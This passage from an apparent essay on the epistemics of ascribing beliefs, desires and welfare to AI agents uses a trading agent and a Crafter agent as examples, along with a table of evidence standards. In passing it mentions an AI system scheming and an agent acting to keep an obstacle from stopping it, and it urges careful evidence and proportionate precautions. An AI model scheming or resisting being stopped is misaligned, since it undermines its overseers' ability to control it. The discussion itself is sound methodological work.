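Other philosophers set a lower bar for mental terms. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the practice of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes his view that any system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". For example, someone playing a chess program can predict that it will move its queen because it "wants" to keep her, but couldn't predict the move by tracing electrical signals. On Dennett's view, the program has beliefs and desires because such predictions succeed, and there is no further question of whether it *really* has them.

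Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note Dennett's requirement that talk of beliefs explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. Without this requirement, even a thermometer might count as "believing" that it is warm. Belief descriptions of the trading agent do poorly by this test. "It wants coins and believes that trading brings in 7" predicts that the agent will trade, but a description of its two estimates predicts that too, along with how many poor trades it will make before it stops. "It believes that the state is taxing it" does worse, because it wrongly predicts that the agent will resume trading when the council announces a repeal.

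The same standard applies to the Crafter agent. "It wants reward and expects to lose some if it stays" may help predict when the agent will enter lava. To justify calling the agent "depressed", the researchers would have to show that that description predicts something more, such as that the agent stops picking up easy rewards within reach.

Refusing to use any such words can also lead to mistakes. A researcher who is sure that model-free agents cannot plan will not look for plans, and may be unprepared when an agent acts to keep an obstacle from stopping it. A single failed test is also weak support for the claim that "the agent does not understand taxes." If nobody has run a suitable test, "we have no evidence that it does" is more accurate.

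In the 1980s, the ethologist Gordon Burghardt proposed a middle course called critical anthropomorphism. Scientists use what they know about an animal's senses and way of life to imagine its situation, which helps them think of hypotheses to test. The psychologist Clive Wynne objects that this is unscientific, and Burghardt replies that it is a source of hypotheses, not an explanation. Comparing the Crafter agent to a person with nothing left to hope for could be useful in this way, since it could lead researchers to check what the agent expects just before it enters lava, but the comparison becomes a problem when it appears among the results.

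Summerfield and colleagues argue that the importance of an outcome shouldn't change how researchers assess the evidence for it. People may be tempted to accept weaker evidence that an AI system is scheming, because waiting for proof could be dangerous. But a company can take precautions against a possibility it considers unproven, as a homeowner does when she buys fire insurance.

### Claims about the trading agent

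The table applies this to an agent that loses coins when it trades. Some of the tests need more inputs or actions than the original trading agent has.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It trades less when more is taken. | Counts of its trades at different deductions | It trades as often at 7 coins as at 3. |
| It trades less *because* more is taken. | Runs in which the programmer changes only the deduction | Its trading falls just as much in matched runs with no change. |
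| It acts on a learned cost. | An estimate that falls after poor trades and affects its choices | Changing the estimate makes no difference to what it does. |
| It has learned how the loss depends on the posted rate. | The right first response to rates it has never seen | It has to lose coins at each new rate before it adjusts. |
| It represents the deduction. | An internal state that tracks the deduction separately from earnings, guides its choices and can be wrong | The state changes in the same way when customers simply pay less. |
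| It distinguishes taxes from other losses. | Different first responses to a tax and an equal theft or fee, in unfamiliar cases | The difference disappears when both notices carry the same stamp, although other evidence still tells them apart. |
| It reports that it is taxed. | A statement that comes from its own state and changes with it | It uses the same words when it has learned that a gang takes the coins. |
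| It knows it is taxed. | A correct grasp of the payment as a tax, based on good evidence and available for other uses | It was guessing, or it cannot tell a tax from extortion when shown the difference. |

A claim lower in the table doesn't always imply the claims above it. For example, a trader can know she is taxed and still trade as much as she did before the tax.

Adding "may" to a claim does not turn it into one from higher in the table. "The agent may know it is taxed" still suggests the last claim to the reader, and it leaves out what the researchers observed. "The agent made 40% fewer trades after the deduction rose" reports the observation, so the reader can decide how much more to believe.

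### From cost to harm

None of the claims in the table implies that the deduction is bad *for* the agent. A tax can burden a company or a trading agent in the sense that it leaves them with less, but it harms an agent only if the agent has a welfare that losing coins can reduce. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a system can have wellbeing without being conscious, if it can possess at least one thing that is good for its possessor, such as knowledge or a satisfied desire. Their argument concerns language agents, which combine a language model with memory and plans, and they accept that theories may disagree about simpler systems. On some theories they discuss, even a simple reinforcement learning agent could have beliefs if it responded to changes in ways that promoted its goals. So on a generous view the deduction might frustrate a desire for coins, but someone would first have to show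 that the agent has such a desire and that satisfying it is good for the agent. Other philosophers hold that only conscious beings have a welfare, or, in a version that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute to Lee, only beings capable of consciousness. If harm requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, we would need evidence that losing coins can feel like something to the agent, which a prediction error of −4 does not provide.
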